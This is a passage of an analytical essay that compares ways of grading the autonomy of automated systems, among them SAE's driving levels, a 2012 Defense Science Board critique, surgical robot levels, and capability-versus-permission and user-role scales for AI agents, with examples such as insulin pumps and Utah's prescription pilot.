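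This test counts "both" as a no, which loses information about the pump. But adding a third answer for shared functions would make a single scale even less adequate, because there would be 2,187 profiles and the scale could include at most 15 of them.

A defender of a single scale could object to this comparison because SAE rates features, not whole products. With overnight dosing rated as a separate feature, the pump holds five functions, including both that the retinal software holds, so it ranks higher. This is a good argument for rating features, but the ranking depends on counting the veto of a physician who usually cannot judge the photographs. If that veto does not count, the retinal software gains a function that the pump lacks, and the two again cannot be ranked.

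Even when products are split into features, some pairs cannot be ranked on one scale. IDx-DR interprets but does not execute. The AquaBeam prostate robot executes, but it does not interpret, because the surgical team completes its map.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

The American military had a similar problem before SAE published its levels. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers, recommended that the Department of Defense "abandon the use of 'levels of autonomy'". The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and thought the levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how the computer and its operator work together.

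It also objected that levels imply a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a system can be at several levels at once, because a person may have to take part in some functions while the computer handles others. At dinner, for example, an insulin pump adjusts the basal rate by itself but relies on the user to give the meal dose.

Instead of levels, the task force proposed three questions about a design: who is assigned each function at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how these assignments change between phases of the mission; and what the design sacrifices. For example, a system that produces very precise results in familiar situations may become brittle in unfamiliar ones. A hospital could adapt these questions fairly easily by replacing the ranks with the clinician, the department and the hospital's management, and the mission with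 an operation or a course of treatment.

In 2012, the Defense Science Board's task force argued that autonomy levels do not help people design systems, though it thought the military was using too little autonomy. SAE wanted its levels to help people communicate and to settle the scope of laws, so this criticism does not show that J3016 fails at its own purpose. It is a stronger objection to using a medical scale as a development plan, with each new product expected to reach the next level.

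### Capability, permission and the user's role

More recent proposals replace the single level with several descriptions, or narrow what the level measures. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends the four dimensions applied to Utah's prescription pilot, so that one label does not hide differences between systems. But it also keeps an ordered scale of low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy. The level rises with the robot's capability and falls with human involvement, so it is unclear where a very capable robot under constant supervision belongs.

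The review's summary of trial evidence rates four of its nine entries "low to assistant autonomy", a range instead of a level. One of these is a robot for delivering a drug beneath the retina, where the surgeon operates the instrument remotely and makes every clinical decision. SAE forbids in-between levels, but for these robots, describing what the surgeon does is more informative than either label.

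Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two five-level scales. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, which needed a way to approve AI agents for internal use. The scales rate what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). Reviewers assess capability first, which sets an upper limit on permission, and then choose a permission level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls it, the company should redesign the application.

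The reasoning comes from ordinary workplaces, where a capable employee may still need a signature. Permission depends heavily on whether an action can be undone. Zheng and colleagues regard an agent's changes to stored code as reversible, but not its commands to a chemical plant.

This separation suits Utah's pilot well because only the state's permission changes from phase to phase. A single level would rise without showing whether the software had improved or the state had relaxed its rules.

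The upper limit is less convincing for medical devices. Zheng and colleagues place a system that only runs a forecasting model at C1, which would limit it to A1. An insulin controller that does little more than forecast glucose would also be C1, yet it changes doses all night without approval. That is closer to A4, where people set goals and constraints but do not approve individual actions. Poor reasoning is a good reason to withhold autonomy from a general-purpose office agent, but an insulin pump can have more autonomy because its task is so narrow.

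In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) avoid the difficulty by separating autonomy from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without its user. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background has low agency and high autonomy, much like an insulin pump.

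Feng et al. name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level is a design choice, they describe the same agent, with the same tools, handling the same request for research on the economic impact of generative AI at different levels. At Feng Level 1, the user is the operator and plans the research, and the agent helps on demand. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.

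At Feng's Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's views. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take control directly, whereas a system at SAE Level 3 must hand over as soon as the user asks. Feng's Level 3 adds a sixth meaning of the term, and the difference could be dangerous for a clinician who had learned the driving levels.

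The role names are more useful than the level numbers because "approver" gives a physician some idea of what to do and "Level 4" does not. However, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In Utah, the patient requests the renewal and a physician approves it, so the approver is not the user. A role-based label would have to name a role for each person involved. A credit decision, for example, would need one for the applicant as well as the underwriter.

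### The case for a single number

People would have to remember more to use any of these alternatives. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers, risk managers and engineers may all take part in rating an agent, and that people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. They limited each scale to five levels partly for this reason. The concern applies even more to a patient, or to a nurse who uses several automated devices in one shift. Few people would read a seven-part profile on a label, even though it is accurate.

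A common scale also gives a field a shared language, as the Yang levels did for surgical robotics despite their flaws. But Yang and colleagues did not expect the levels to be enough, and also wanted general categories for the tasks, environments, technology and risks of medical robots. They called a framework for these categories an important first step. Later scales included similar levels more often than they included such categories.

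Another argument for a single scale is that lawmakers need simple thresholds, but a threshold can use one function without ranking the others. China's driving standard can refer to two numbered levels, and a rule that listed seven functions would be harder to write and enforce. However, Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a decision is solely automated, and the boundary between CPT Levels II and III depends on whether a clinician can stop an action before it happens. Legislators can likewise choose the function that matters for the harm in question, without bringing in all the others as a rule based on a level would.

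The weakest argument for one ordered scale is that it helps the public understand these systems. A number is easy to remember, but people interpret it using what they know from other scales, so anyone who knows the driving levels could easily misread Yang Level 4.

A single scale is also useful only if different people assign the same level to the same system. Zheng and colleagues make this a design principle because a rating can determine whether a company deploys an agent. A test could give several raters the same product descriptions and have them record who holds each of the seven functions before they choose a level. If they agreed on the functions but chose different levels, the scale would be at fault. Disagreement about the functions would more likely come from the product descriptions, and rewriting the levels would not fix it.
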